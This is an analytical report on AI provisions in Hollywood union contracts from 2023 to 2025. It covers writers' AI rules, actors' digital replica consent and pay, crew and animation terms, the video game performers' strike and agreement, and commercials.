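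The writers therefore had no right in 2023 to be asked, told or paid when a studio trained a system on their scripts. The directors had obtained a promise to discuss payment, though this may have helped them no more in practice. The 2026 contract added a duty to notify the guild of certain training licences.

Unlike the directors' letter, Article 72 is part of the main contract and has no expiry date of its own.

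### What studios may still do

Reactions to the settlement went to extremes. Tom Davenport, a professor of information technology at Babson College, told Coyle that it "pretty much" ensured that any AI would work alongside humans. That reading is too generous, because Article 72 doesn't require a studio to have a person work with the AI. The media executive Barry Diller told CNBC that the negotiators had "ended up with a paragraph that protected nothing from no one". Diller overlooks the pay rules, which are worth tens of thousands of dollars on a single script.

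Studios may generate as much text as they like for their own use. An executive could use a program to generate fifty thriller premises, discard them all and commission a writer to develop an unrelated idea. Paragraph C would not apply because the writer would never receive the AI text as the basis for a script.

The article also leaves studios free to use AI to read scripts. Studios receive more scripts than executives can read, so they have traditionally employed people to summarise and assess them. Software could do this work and recommend which scripts to reject. The definition of generative AI excludes programs built for "operational and analytical functions", which may cover some of these tools. Even if a tool uses generative AI, its report on a script is not a draft that anyone must rewrite. A writer could lose a sale because of such a report without learning that it existed.

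The guild sometimes has to use other rules to deal with uses of AI that Article 72 does not cover. Article 72 does not mention transcription, for example, but the WGA's current guidance, *Artificial Intelligence*, tells members to refuse AI transcription of a pitch meeting because a transcript amounts to leaving free written material behind. That objection comes from the guild's long campaign against unpaid writing.

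The article also does not fix the number of writers a studio must hire. The settlement set minimum staffs for television series and high-budget subscription streaming in separate terms that do not depend on AI. Once a studio has approved a season of 7 to 12 episodes, the season needs at least five writers. The guild's May proposal would have required seven for an eight-episode season. A studio that once employed eight writers on such a season could therefore use AI to help it manage with five.

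The staffing minimum also has an exception when one writer is employed to write every episode of a season. If AI, used with the company's consent, made that practical, the minimum would not prevent it. Cinema films have no writers' room, so the main safeguard for their writers is the fee.

### Whether anyone can detect undisclosed use

The disclosure rule relies on the company to reveal where a text came from. An executive could generate an outline with AI, retype it and present it as the studio's own idea, and the writer would have no reliable way to tell. On the high-budget film in the example above, hiding the draft's origin could also save the company as much as $80,747 in minimum pay.

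AI use is harder to hide in a complete screenplay than in an outline or a page of notes, which are less likely to be scrutinized when credits are decided. When a company proposes writing credits, it must notify the guild and every participating writer. If the credits go to arbitration, it must also hand over all available material by those writers, along with any source material. A company that passed off an AI screenplay as human work would therefore eventually have to name a false author.

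The guild relies partly on its members to report problems. In guidance updated in November 2026, it asks writers to contact its research department if a company asks them to use AI or gives them AI-generated material. It has also appointed an AI Advisory Committee, co-chaired by Deric Hughes and John Rogers, to follow what writers encounter at work. Members' reports can reveal patterns across productions that no single writer would notice, but writers who hope to work for the same studio again have a reason not to report.

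The contract also requires each company to meet the guild at least twice a year, if the guild asks, to review the company's current and intended uses of generative AI in developing and producing films and programmes. These meetings are subject to confidentiality agreements, which may limit what the guild can tell its members. Paragraph G preserves the guild's right under federal labour law to seek information "necessary and relevant" to enforcing the article.

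The right to information is the stronger tool, because a company that wrongly refuses a request risks a charge before the NLRB. The guild could ask for earlier versions of an outline or records of the software an executive used. But Article 72 does not require companies to keep such records or submit to routine audits. The guild also needs some reason to suspect a particular project before it can ask a useful question, and a writer, an assistant or someone else inside the production will usually have to provide it.

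## November 2023: what the actors' settlement says about digital copies of performers

When the writers returned to work in late September 2023, the actors had been on strike for more than ten weeks. Software can write a script without imitating any particular writer, but a digital copy of an actor uses that actor's face or voice. SAG-AFTRA therefore focused on consent and pay for these copies, which its contract calls digital replicas.

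### The quarrel over scanning background actors

On 13 July 2023, as the union declared its strike, its chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, accused the studios of proposing to scan background actors (extras with no lines) for one day's pay. CBS News reported him as saying that the company would then own the likeness "for the rest of eternity, on any project they want", without consent or further payment. The AMPTP (2023) had just described its AI offer as "groundbreaking".

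The AMPTP denied the accusation the same day in its *Statement From Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers Regarding False Claim* (2023). It said its "current" proposal let a company use the replica only in the film the background actor was hired for. Any other use would require the actor's consent and separate bargaining, with a minimum payment.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. The AMPTP complained four days later that the union was ignoring offers made verbally on 12 July, so Crabtree-Ireland may have been describing an earlier version. The denial also didn't answer the whole accusation, because it included no promise to pay background actors more than one day's pay for unlimited use within the same film. The union's account also changed, from a day's pay to "half a day's labor" in SAG-AFTRA's *We're Fighting for the Survival of Our Profession* (2023), published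 on 17 July. In its chart of the talks, the union criticised the studios' AI offer in one sentence without quoting it.

Michigan Public (2023) reported during the strike that productions were already scanning background actors, some of whom did not expect it. One of them, Kreuzer, told Capital & Main that she had felt pressured to agree. The production had asked whether she was available for weeks of shooting but never called her again after the scan. This explains why the accusation that replicas were taking actors' work was believable, though it does not prove that hers did.

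### What changed during the strike

By 18 July the two sides publicly agreed that using a performer's likeness to generate a new performance required consent and payment. The AMPTP said this also applied to background actors when a company reused a replica later. The two sides still disagreed about how much an actor could sign away at once and which uses needed no consent.

In October, SAG-AFTRA told members that the companies still wanted actors to consent on the first day of employment to the use of a replica across "an entire cinematic universe". An actor hired for one superhero film could have lost the right to refuse the use of a replica in any sequel. Under the final contract, an actor can consent at hiring to the use of a replica in a series of films only if the company names each film and describes the use in each. The consent is valid for a later film only if the company also employs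 the actor on that film, or the actor has died by the time production starts.

The studios made what they called their "last, best and final" offer in early November. On day 116 of the strike, the talks were stuck on a clause that would have let companies use scans of dead performers without consent from the estate or the union, according to TVLine's *Proposed No-Consent Use Of Dead, Scanned Actors Holds Up SAG-AFTRA Talks*. Fortune (2023) reported that critics on social media named it the "Zombie Clause".

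The dispute also involved actors employed under Schedule F, the contract terms that in 2023 covered performers earning more than $65,000 for a cinema film or $32,000 for a television episode. According to Common Dreams, the studios had offered to pay for making replicas of these actors, but the union also wanted them paid whenever a company reused a scan.

The two sides settled on 8 November, and the union suspended the 118-day strike just after midnight. The union won protections for dead performers. If a performer did not give consent while alive, the company must now get it from their authorised representative, or ask the union if nobody can identify or find that person. The studios did better on actors employed under Schedule F. The contract requires no extra payment for making replicas of these actors or using them in the same film. It sets no minimum fee for using the replicas in another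 film, although the company must still get consent and bargain for that use.

### Replicas made with the performer's participation

The final wording is in SAG-AFTRA's *2023 Memorandum of Agreement*. For actors with speaking parts, the most important category is the "employment-based digital replica", which a company makes in connection with a job under the contract and with the performer's physical participation. The replica is used to show the performer in footage or sound they did not record. For example, a production might scan an actor during the shoot and later add them to a new scene.

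The definition covers any digital technology, whether or not it involves AI. However, the union acknowledged that producers have long used digital effects to copy or alter performers and may continue to do so "consistent with their historical practices". The memorandum does not list those practices, so whenever a new tool produces a familiar effect, a studio can argue that its use is a historical practice.

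#### Consent to the scan and to its use

The company needs consent both to make the replica and to use it. It must notify the actor at least 48 hours before the scan, or at hiring if that is later. The actor must sign or initial the consent separately from the rest of the contract. SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Digital Replicas* (2024) tells members that a company must also obtain the consent 48 hours ahead, but the memorandum sets that deadline only for the notice.

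Consent to use the replica must include a "reasonably specific description" of the intended use. The memorandum does not define the phrase. A clause stating that the replica will drive a car in a chase scene would probably qualify, but one allowing any use the story requires probably would not. SAG-AFTRA argues in its *FAQs on AI* that an arbitrator would read the phrase as requiring a specific description. That is a reasonable prediction, but the contract leaves the decision to the arbitrator.

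The actor's employment contract may include both consents if the replica is for the same film. To use the replica in another film, or in another medium such as a video game, the company must return to the actor after hiring, describe the new use and bargain over it, except for a named series of films. The minimum fee for the new use is the day performer rate, or the minimum in another SAG-AFTRA contract if one covers that work.

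An actor's consent remains valid after death unless the actor limited it, so heirs cannot withdraw a broad permission. An actor who wants the family to decide must say so in the original consent.

The union tells members that the employer owns everything it creates from their work on a film, and does not claim that actors own their replicas. It describes the consent rule as a negotiated limit on the employer's rights.

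#### What the actor earns

Suppose that in early 2024 a studio hired an actor at the minimum rate for one day on a cinema film, then used the actor's replica for scenes that would have taken the actor four more days. The minimum day rate was about $1,158, calculated by taking the rates in AMPTP's *2026-30 SAG-AFTRA Agreement Wage Tables* (2026) and reversing the rises agreed in 2023. The studio would owe $1,158 for the day the actor worked and $4,632 for the replica, a total of $5,790. If it called the actor in on a separate day for the scan, it would owe another $1,158. At the rate in force since July 2026, $1,283, the four replica days would come to $5,132.

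The minimum for a weekly performer was about $4,019, so if the five days fell within one working week, the studio would have paid less in wages by hiring the actor for the week than by using the replica. A replica is more attractive when the scenes are spread over a longer shoot, because the formula counts only the days the actor would have worked. It excludes overtime and the idle days between scenes, which a company must often pay for when an actor works in person. The studio might also save on sets, travel and crew, which the actors' contract does not regulate.

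The company estimates the number of days. It must make a good-faith effort and use objective criteria, but if it decided that the scenes would have taken three days instead of four, the actor would lose $1,158. To challenge the estimate, the union would need something like the shooting schedule, which the production controls.

The actor also receives residuals if the replica's scenes stay in the film and would have earned residuals if the actor had performed them. When a residuals formula depends on time worked and salary, the company must count the replica's work along with the actor's own. In the example, the calculation would include five days instead of one.

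#### When a replica earns nothing extra

The producer owes no extra pay for a replica's work if the actor's existing fee would have covered the same work in person. In the memorandum's example, a "major role" performer on a one-hour television episode works for three days, and the replica does the equivalent of another three. The performer's fee already covers six days, so the producer owes nothing more for the replica. The formula therefore gives the most protection to actors hired by the day and much less to regular cast members and guest stars.

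A company also owes nothing for using a replica in a scene that the actor performed in person, for instance to move the actor from the front seat of a car to the back. In Backstage's *Unpacking SAG-AFTRA's New AI Regulations*, entertainment lawyer Tara Aaron-Stelluto extended this reasoning to *An American Pickle*, in which Seth Rogen plays both a grandfather and a grandson. Aaron-Stelluto said that no additional pay would have been due if one of the two had been a replica acting beside the real Rogen. That stretches the car example, which involves only one character. However, a star of Rogen's standing would probably work under Schedule F and get nothing extra for that reason.

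The rules on using a replica do not cover stunts that would put a person in serious danger, or scenes in which nobody could recognise the performer, such as when the character is masked. They also exclude performance capture, in which equipment records an actor's performance to create a digital character. After decades of pressure, the studios confirmed in the same settlement that performance capture is covered work, which gave those actors the contract's other protections.

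### Replicas made without the performer's participation

A studio can build an actor's likeness from other material without scanning the actor. The contract calls the result an "independently created digital replica" if it gives the clear impression of being a real, identifiable performer playing a character, and the studio has not employed that performer for the role. For example, the rule would apply if a studio used old films to build a younger version of a retired star and cast it as a detective.

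Before it exploits the replica, the studio must obtain the performer's signed consent, with a reasonably specific description of the use, and bargain over the fee. It could therefore build and test a replica before asking. The clause sets no minimum fee and provides no residuals, requiring only that the studio make pension and health contributions on whatever it pays. A famous actor can probably negotiate a good fee without a minimum, but an unknown one has less protection here than under the rules for scans.

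If a studio scans an actor for one film and uses the digital replica in another, the replica still counts as employment-based. The studio cannot treat it as independently created to avoid paying the day-rate minimum.

The main exception is for uses that the First Amendment protects, such as satire, criticism, docudrama and biography. The exception does not apply to employment-based replicas. The definition also covers only replicas that play a character, so the clause does not apply to a replica that portrays the actor, for example in a film about the actor's life. State laws on likeness might still restrict that use.

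### Replicas of background actors

The notice and consent rules for background actors resemble those for scanned principal performers. The company must give 48 hours' notice of a scan, describe the intended use and obtain a separate signature. It owes the background actor a day's pay if the scan takes place on a day without other work. To use the digital copy in another film, even in a planned series, the company must obtain consent after hiring and offer at least the background actor's daily minimum.

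Pay differs most when the company uses the replica in the same film. The company owes a background actor nothing more unless it puts the replica in a principal role, in which case it must pay the minimum for a principal performer, with residuals. The contract rules out unlimited reuse on other projects without consent, the worst part of Crabtree-Ireland's accusation, but a background actor may still receive only one day's pay for a replica that appears throughout a film.

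Two job protections limit this. Under one, a company may not use a replica to avoid hiring the same background actor. The union told a worried member that a production that would have hired the person for a week could not use the replica instead. The rule may be hard to enforce in a case like Kreuzer's, because a production that had not yet promised any dates could say that it never needed the person for longer.

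A company also may not use replicas to meet the contract's "coverage maximums", the daily limits up to which it must hire background actors on union terms. To fill a stadium, a studio would have to hire people up to the limit and could then use replicas for the rest of the crowd. The settlement raised the West Coast limits to match those on the East Coast, which SAG-AFTRA (2023) expected to create 10,700 more days of covered work a year. For background actors, this may be worth more than the consent rule. The replica rules do not apply to "tiling", an older method of enlarging a crowd by repeating footage of the same people.

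Protection is less certain for earlier scans. Some background actors had signed employment vouchers that let a company use their "simulated likeness and voice". SAG-AFTRA maintains that such language is void because replicas are a mandatory subject of bargaining, and it repeats this position in *A.I. Background Basics* (2024). In its FAQs, the union admitted that it had no arbitration decisions supporting this view. It also assured members that the new rules would govern any future use of an old scan. The memorandum is narrower than that assurance. Its background rules apply to people employed from about three months after ratification, and before then companies only had to "endeavor to comply" where practicable.

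### Digital changes to a recorded performance

The contract also covers digital alteration, in which a company changes what an actor has already recorded rather than making a replica for a new scene. The company must get the actor's consent and provide a reasonably specific description of the change, but it doesn't need consent if the footage or sound "remains substantially as scripted, performed and/or recorded". For example, a company would need consent to turn a character's denial of a murder into a confession, but not to remove a cough.

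The contract then lists changes that never need consent, including editing for cosmetics, wardrobe, noise, timing, continuity, pitch and clarity, and dubbing where the older contract already permitted it. A company may also alter a principal performer's voice and lip movements to fit a foreign language, or change dialogue to sell the film in a particular market. The memorandum's example is replacing a line about a plane crash in the version shown on flights.

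Suppose the actor in the earlier example swore in the scene filmed in person. The studio could use software to replace the word and adjust the actor's lips to get a rating for a wider audience. It would need no new consent and owe no extra pay, even though the audience would hear the actor say a word they never recorded. By contrast, the replica's four days of new scenes would require a signed description and a payment of $4,632.

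A studio could not use the ratings exception to add obscenities, because the memorandum limits it to changes that widen the audience. But the list also exempts "an adjustment in dialogue or narration", with no limit on the size of the adjustment. Read broadly, the phrase would allow many of the changes for which the main rule requires consent. An arbitrator would have good reason to read it narrowly, because the surrounding items are mostly routine post-production work.

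The "substantially as scripted" exception also applies to replicas, where it causes a similar problem. If an actor never filmed a scripted scene, a studio might claim that a replica could perform it without consent because the result matched the script. The actor could answer that a scene cannot "remain" as scripted if nobody recorded it, and that the consent rule was written for this kind of new footage. The actor seems to have the better argument. Even if the studio won, it would still owe pay for the replica's days, because payment does not depend on whether consent was necessary.

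Principal performers get no separate payment for digital alteration, even when it requires consent. But if a company alters a background actor's face to make them appear to speak a line, it must upgrade them to a day performer.

### Synthetic performers, training and enforcement

The 2023 contract also covered "synthetic performers", AI-generated figures that seem human but are not recognisable as any real person. If a company used one in a human role that a covered performer would otherwise have played, it had to notify the union and give the union a chance to bargain over "appropriate consideration, if any".

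The studios promised the actors little more about AI training than they had promised the directors. They agreed to meet the union regularly to discuss payment, "if any", for using recorded performances to train AI that would create synthetic performers. Like the other two unions, the actors also obtained twice-yearly meetings with each company on its use of generative AI.

The union can take any breach of the replica rules to arbitration, but the arbitrator can award only money. An actor who finds an unauthorised replica in a finished film cannot use the contract to make the studio remove it. A studio close to a release date might therefore find it cheaper to risk a claim than to reshoot, especially if the actor's daily rate is low.

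According to the union, a studio that already has an actor's consent to use a digital replica may keep using it during a strike, within the terms of that consent. The union says this would not weaken a strike. That is probably true while studios use replicas for only small amounts of work, but it becomes less certain if they collect detailed consents for whole films in advance.

### Is consent at hiring free?

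Shaan Sharma, a member of the union's national board who voted against the deal, argued that an actor who needs a job cannot refuse a scan. "Consent at the time of employment isn't consent. It's coercion," Sharma said (*SAG-AFTRA leaders defend AI protections*, Los Angeles Times, 2023).

The union acknowledged in its FAQs that a producer can refuse to hire someone who will not agree to a replica. It argued that producers could already make scanning a condition of employment and had been less open about it. Under the new rules, actors would at least learn about the scan in advance and could decide whether they still wanted the job.

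Sharma's objection is strong for the film on which the actor is hired. The actors' contract has no equivalent of the writers' protection against having to use AI software, and a newcomer will usually sign the clause that a star can strike out. The objection is weaker for later films, because the company generally has to ask again after the actor has the job. Even at hiring, the actor keeps the right to a description of the use and to any pay the formula provides.

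Critics also feared that companies would decide for themselves what the exceptions covered. Matthew Modine, another board member who opposed the deal, called it "purposefully vague" and said that "consent is surrender" (Dalton, 2023, *SAG-AFTRA strike that crippled Hollywood is officially over*). Crabtree-Ireland acknowledged that the terms were imperfect but said that no strike, however long, could have stopped AI, and that the union had "pushed our leverage to the max". Fran Drescher, the union's president, argued that the union needed some language in the contract to build on in later negotiations.

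Nobody can test whether a longer strike would have produced tighter exceptions. One member, Bond, told The New Republic that a negotiator had explained the settlement to her by saying, "We didn't feel like you guys could hold out any longer". That fits Crabtree-Ireland's view that the union's leverage had peaked, but it also suggests that when the strike ended depended on the members' finances as well as the merits of the AI terms.

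### The ratification vote

The union's board approved the deal by 86% to 14%, and members ratified it on 5 December with 78.33% in favour on a turnout of 38.15%. Members voted using an 18-page summary because the two sides were still drafting the full text, which is dated the day after voting closed. Sharma, who opposed the deal, explained that this was normal because the union and the AMPTP had to agree on the final wording together. But members could not check the exceptions in the contract language before they voted.

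The approval was lower than the writers' near-unanimous vote but not unusual for the actors. Los Angeles Times' *SAG-AFTRA members easily ratify new contract after actors' strike* (2023) puts approval of earlier contracts at 74% in 2020, 76% in 2017 and 92% in 2014. All members could vote, but only about 60,000 of them worked under the contract, so the result does not show what the actors most likely to be scanned thought of the contract.

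AI was the main source of dissent, according to Dalton. Crabtree-Ireland guessed that without the issue, 99% of members would have approved the deal, which included an immediate 7% rise in most minimums and a new streaming bonus. That figure is probably too high, because about a quarter of voters had rejected the 2017 and 2020 contracts, before AI was a major issue in the talks.

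## 2024 and 2025: crews, animators, video games and advertising

When the actors ratified their film contract in December 2023, most film crews had about eight months left on theirs. The crews' union, IATSE, reached a deal with the AMPTP in late June 2024. The deal covers about 50,000 people, most of them in the Los Angeles area, according to the Los Angeles Times' *What's in the new IATSE deal?* (2024). Over the following year, drivers, animation artists, video game performers and performers in advertisements also got new contracts. The video game and advertising contracts were with employers outside the AMPTP.

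### Film crews

Unlike the actors' rules on replicas, which start from the performer's consent, the crews' rules start from the producer's right to use AI. Both sides acknowledge that right in a letter attached to IATSE's *2024-2027 IA Basic Agreement*. If the union asks, the producer must negotiate over any impact on employees, "as required by law". Labour law already distinguishes a business decision from its effects, so this may add little to what IATSE could have demanded without the letter. But it makes it hard for a producer to argue that the duty to negotiate doesn't cover AI at all.

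#### Who can be told to use AI

A producer may tell a crew member to use AI. The contract covers that work, according to IATSE's *2024 Summary of Basic Agreement Negotiations* (2024), so an editor operating an AI tool is still working on union terms. The main limit is that nobody has to write prompts "in any manner that results in the displacement of any covered employee". For example, a producer could require a set designer to generate alternative versions of a room, but not if doing so put the film's illustrator out of work.

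Ivy Kagan Bierman, the labour lawyer who had defended the directors' consultation clause, thought this went further than the other guilds' terms. In Loeb & Loeb's *How IATSE's AI Protections Are More Evolved Than the Other Guilds* (2024), she said that it stopped producers from using AI to displace employees and kept one employee from having to displace another. The second point is right, but the first overstates the protection, because neither the letter nor the union's summary contains a general promise not to displace anyone. The prompt clause limits what a producer can require, so it might not help the illustrator if the set designer volunteered. Displacement would also be hard to show if the producer had never hired an illustrator.

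Crew members may request a consultation about the use of AI, whereas the company must consult directors even if they don't ask. A producer can refuse to let an employee use AI, as it can under the writers' and directors' contracts. Employees who bring their own AI system negotiate a rental fee for it, just as a sound recordist might charge for equipment. The employer must cover an employee's liability for using AI, except in cases of gross negligence or wilful misconduct. An illustrator told to use an image generator would therefore not normally have to pay if the result infringed someone's copyright.

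Crews won stronger protections than actors on body scans. A producer can refuse to hire an actor who won't agree to a replica, but it can't make a scan a condition of employment for a crew member, and the consent form must say so. The producer must also show the form to the union before giving it to employees. Producers have much less reason to scan a camera operator than an actor, so they probably gave up little by agreeing to these terms.

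#### What happens to displaced workers

The agreement set up a committee to develop AI training, which does not guarantee each displaced worker a new skill or a job. Many of the local unions' contracts offer more concrete help through older "technological change" clauses, which provide severance pay and retraining for displaced workers, according to *IATSE Agreement Clears the Way to Use Artificial Intelligence as a Tool*. In 2024 the parties extended these clauses to cover changes resulting from AI at West Coast locals that lacked them.

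The extension has an exception for experiments. A producer may test whether an AI system works well enough on a real production, using IATSE members temporarily. The letter does not count such a test as a technological change and sets no time limit on it. A producer could therefore delay its obligations by continuing to call its new editing system a trial, although the union could argue that the system's primary purpose was no longer testing.

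*IATSE Agreement Clears the Way* also reported that producers could not outsource AI work to non-union labour. The union's summary describes narrower protections. It says the contract covers AI work that an employer assigns to an employee, and separately requires the employer to tell the union before subcontracting any covered work. Notice gives IATSE time to object but doesn't by itself keep the work with its members. The prompt clause also doesn't cover people who work outside the agreement, such as a studio executive who generates concept art before the film has a crew.

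### Drivers and other basic crafts

The Teamsters negotiated alongside unions representing electricians, plumbers, plasterers and labourers. This group, known as the Hollywood Basic Crafts, covered about 7,600 workers. The Teamsters' Local 399 represents drivers, mechanics, animal trainers and location managers, among others. Its members approved the agreement for drivers and several related jobs by 96% (Kilkenny and Cho, *Hollywood Basic Crafts Overwhelmingly Ratify New Deal With Studios and Streamers*, 1 August 2024).

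For drivers, the most obvious threat from AI is self-driving trucks. Reports conflict on what the Teamsters obtained. The Los Angeles Times' *Hollywood Teamsters and other crew unions reach tentative deals with studios* (2024) listed AI and autonomous vehicles among the subjects of the new agreements. But according to *Teamsters Relieved Contentious Talks Are Over*, the union dropped its AI proposals towards the end of the talks, along with a demand for one driver per truck. The AMPTP assured the union that the studios had no plans to use driverless trucks.

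Both reports could be true if the agreements contain some weaker wording on AI, or if the Los Angeles Times counted the assurance as a term. The assurance is weak because it describes the studios' plans in 2024, and a studio could change its plans a year later without making it false. The demand for one driver per truck might have protected more jobs, because it would have applied to ordinary trucks too, but the studios objected to the cost.

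### Animation artists

The Animation Guild is a local union within IATSE, but it negotiates its own contract with the studios. It represents artists, writers and technicians who make animated films and series, mainly around Los Angeles. Many of them draw characters, backgrounds and storyboards, which are close to what image generators produce, so they had more to fear from AI than most people on a film set.

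In the 2024 talks, the Animation Guild wanted minimum staffing and a way to stop studios from replacing its members' work with generative AI. The November deal relied mostly on notice and consultation. Artists would learn when a job required them to use generative AI and could ask to discuss alternatives, but the studio would still make the decision.

Several members of the guild's negotiating committee publicly opposed the deal, including Mike Rianda, who directed *The Mitchells vs. the Machines*. They objected mainly that studios could still require artists to use AI and could use it to employ fewer of them. About three-quarters of those who voted nevertheless approved the contract in December 2024.

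The opponents were right that consultation gives artists limited protection. An artist who asks to paint a background by hand may get a meeting and then be told to use the software. A strike might not have won more, because animation studios already sent much of their work abroad and could have sent more. The contract does not cover artists at those foreign studios, so a studio could also get AI-assisted drawings from them without triggering the guild's rules.

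### Video games: the dispute over movement performers

Actors who voice cartoons and video games belong to SAG-AFTRA but work under different contracts from film actors. The union's Interactive Media Agreement covers voice acting, motion capture and stunts for games, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *New SAG-AFTRA 2025 Interactive Media Agreement Approved by Members* (2025). Video game employers bargain as a separate group, which includes Activision, Electronic Arts, Take-Two and a Disney company.

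The previous agreement was due to expire on 7 November 2022, according to an interim contract SAG-AFTRA offered to game producers. The two sides extended it month to month while they negotiated. Performers went on strike on 26 July 2024, still without an agreement on AI.

One of the hardest questions was whether the AI rules would protect movement performers. In motion capture, sensors record a performer's movements for a character such as a soldier, a dragon or a robot. The audience may have no way of recognising the performer from the character's walk or sword fight, so a rule that protects only recognisable faces and voices leaves out much of this work.

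SAG-AFTRA's chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, insisted in June 2024 that protections apply to all members who perform in games, "including movement performers" (SAG-AFTRA, 2024). The union maintained that its contracts had always covered them. A separate agreement for translating games affirms a "preexisting interpretation" that a performer includes someone doing motion capture (SAG-AFTRA, 2024). In the main talks, however, the two sides reserved their positions on how much work the contract covered.

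The employers objected that they lost track of whose performance was whose during development, except for voices and for performances in cinematics, the scripted film-like scenes between stretches of play. A developer may blend one performer's run with another's turn and then adjust both by hand. The union answered that it needed some way to verify later use, because a performer whose movements went into a library might otherwise never learn how those movements were used.

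SAG-AFTRA's *Comparison of Union and Employer Proposals as of May 2, 2025* (2025) shows how narrow the employers' terms were for replicas made from outside material. By the union's analysis, a replica had to pass four tests before its performer got any protection:

- The performer had recently worked under a SAG-AFTRA contract.
- The replica came from a covered type of material, which excluded purely visual performances.
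- The company used it for a covered type of output, which again excluded purely visual performances.
- The audience could recognise the performer's voice or actual face.

A stunt performer could fail most of these tests. The union complained that a company could even use a live-action film performance to generate movement for a game and owe the performer nothing.

#### What the 2025 agreement protects

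SAG-AFTRA and the game companies reached a tentative agreement on 9 June 2025, and the union suspended its strike two days later, according to GamesBeat's *SAG-AFTRA board approves agreement with game companies on AI and new contract*. Members ratified it in July by 95.04% to 4.96%, according to Graphic Policy's *SAG-AFTRA Members Approve the 2025 Video Game Agreement* (2025). The agreement raised performers' pay by 15.17% immediately, with three further rises of 3%, and runs until 31 October 2028.

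The agreement protects a replica only if it is "objectively identifiable" as a specific performer. In March 2025, SAG-AFTRA wanted companies to identify the performer from business records, such as the performer's work contract. Its animation agreement already used that test, which would have helped video game performers whose voices the software had disguised. The union had conceded this point by May. Davis+Gilbert's *SAG-AFTRA's New Video Game Agreement* (2025) notes that the contract doesn't clearly define the phrase "objectively identifiable", so companies and the union may still disagree about a replica that only some listeners would recognise.

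Movement performers gained partial protection at best. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Inside the New SAG-AFTRA Interactive Media Agreement* describes a visual replica as one that creates new scripted cinematic content. If a company captures a performer's sword fight and uses AI to generate new moves for a monster that players meet throughout the game, those moves appear to fall outside the replica rules, both because they are not in a cinematic and because nobody can identify the performer. The contract still covers the performer's work on the day of the capture.

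The May proposals also included a "secondary performance payment", meant to keep AI from completely displacing performance-capture actors. Companies would owe it when they used an actor's performance in another game, including to generate new material. In the union's version, the payment would be at least 125% of the minimum session fee for each original session. It would cover permanent use, so an actor whose movement appeared in ten sequels would be paid only once.

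#### Consent and its exceptions

For most replicas, the company needs the performer's separate written consent to a reasonably specific description of the use. The description must mention the type of game, the size of the role and any sexual or violent content or slurs, according to Slator's *Voice Actors to Vote on New Video Game Agreement* (2025). These details matter more than they might in film because game companies are secretive and performers often audition without knowing what they are auditioning for.

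A company generally cannot obtain consent for future games when it first hires a performer. If the games belong to a franchise, however, it can ask at the start as long as it describes the intended use. The film contract has a similar exception for a series of films, but it requires the company to name each film. In May the union noted that the two sides still had not agreed on a definition of a franchise. A publisher might claim that two games belong to the same franchise because they share a setting, even if they have different characters.

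The agreement also lets a company use a replica without consent for temporary material in early development, if the franchise has already engaged the performer. The union had opposed this in May, partly because developers do not agree on what counts as temporary or "scratch" material. The agreement also exempts uses such as ordinary processing, like removing noise or changing pitch, and traditional AI built for tasks such as character animation.

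Weaker rules apply if a company makes a replica mainly from material outside the games contract, or by prompting a generator with a performer's name. Like the film contract, the games contract calls this an independently created replica. Davis+Gilbert explains that the performer must have worked under a SAG-AFTRA contract in the previous three years. The company must normally get consent, but there is no minimum fee outside real-time use. It needs no new consent if it gets the replica from a third party that the performer has authorised, such as a voice-licensing company. A performer who signed a broad licence may therefore have their replica used in a game without another chance to refuse.

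#### Pay and usage reports

For a vocal replica, the performer receives a session fee for every 300 lines, averaging about ten words each. A company that generated 1,500 lines for a character would owe five session fees. This ties pay directly to the amount of dialogue, while film's day-based formula does so only indirectly.

The employers had also proposed buying unlimited dialogue for a fixed sum of at least six times scale, covering three years of use in one game. SAG-AFTRA replied that companies would offer this only when they expected to need more than six sessions' worth of material, so a performer with a small role would never get the larger payment and a lead might lose dozens of sessions. The argument is persuasive because the employer would have made the choice, and it knew much more than the performer about how much dialogue it needed.

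Performers can hardly check the dialogue themselves in a game that takes a hundred hours to play, so the company must send a usage report within 90 days of release. According to Frankfurt Kurnit, the report identifies which characters the company used the replica for and explains how it calculated the pay. The union had also asked for a description of what those characters did. Without one, a report could show that a replica supplied 600 lines for a villain, but might not show that half of them were racist abuse the performer had never agreed to.

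#### Replicas during a strike

If a company could keep generating an actor's voice during a strike, it might use that voice to weaken a strike the actor had joined. SAG-AFTRA had accepted this possibility in film, but in games it obtained a right to suspend consent during a strike.

In the version under negotiation in May, the employers made that right conditional on performers repaying part of their fee before the suspension took effect. The union warned that performers could have to repay $6,000 or more for one game, and it removed the condition in its counter-proposal. It also wanted the right to extend to independently created replicas and temporary development work.

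The final agreement has an exception for real-time generation, in which software produces dialogue while someone is playing. Slator reported that once a company has built a replica into a game for this purpose, the performer cannot suspend consent for its use during a strike. The exception is understandable for games people have already bought, since removing a character could break them. But it lets the replica keep producing new lines throughout a dispute, so suspending consent will put less pressure on employers if more games use the technology.

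### Darth Vader in *Fortnite*

In May 2025, during the strike, *Fortnite* introduced a Darth Vader who could hold conversations with players. Software imitated the voice of James Earl Jones, who had died the previous year and whose family had consented. The dispute that followed was about other actors who had imitated Jones's Vader in games, because the software could now do their work.

In its charge against Llama Productions, SAG-AFTRA alleged that the company gave no notice and did not bargain before software took over work in the bargaining unit. The union did not object to an estate licensing a voice.

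A consent rule cannot solve this problem, because the imitators had no right to refuse the use of Jones's voice and the AI voice was not a replica of theirs. The 2025 agreement would give them little more, because its minimum pay for real-time replicas goes to the performer whose voice the company has copied. The language the two sides had agreed on by early May only acknowledged that human performance is important and that using generative AI instead could affect jobs.

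The charge has not led to a Board ruling, and a ruling for the union would not necessarily have made Llama hire an imitator. In a case like this, the union mainly stands to gain the chance to bargain before the change, when it can still ask for pay or a human role in return.

### Advertising: replicas with a clear price

Performers in advertisements settled the same spring without a strike. DLA Piper (2025), writing for advertisers, called the deal SAG-AFTRA's first major agreement since 2022 reached without one. Members ratified the Commercials Contracts on 21 May 2025, according to SAG-AFTRA (2025). The contracts cover principal performers and extras in commercials, including audio advertisements, and bind advertisers and agencies that have signed them. The Joint Policy Committee (JPC) bargains for the employers.

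The memorandum from SAG-AFTRA (2025) explains consent with a detailed example of a yogurt advertisement. A performer agrees that their replica may float to show how light the yogurt is. The advertiser can later show the replica on a magic carpet, since this conveys the same idea, but needs new consent to show it meditating on a mountain. The advertiser can change the colour of the performer's shirt without asking, but not the performer's hair, eyes or accent. The film contract uses the same phrase, "reasonably specific description", but gives far less guidance on its meaning.

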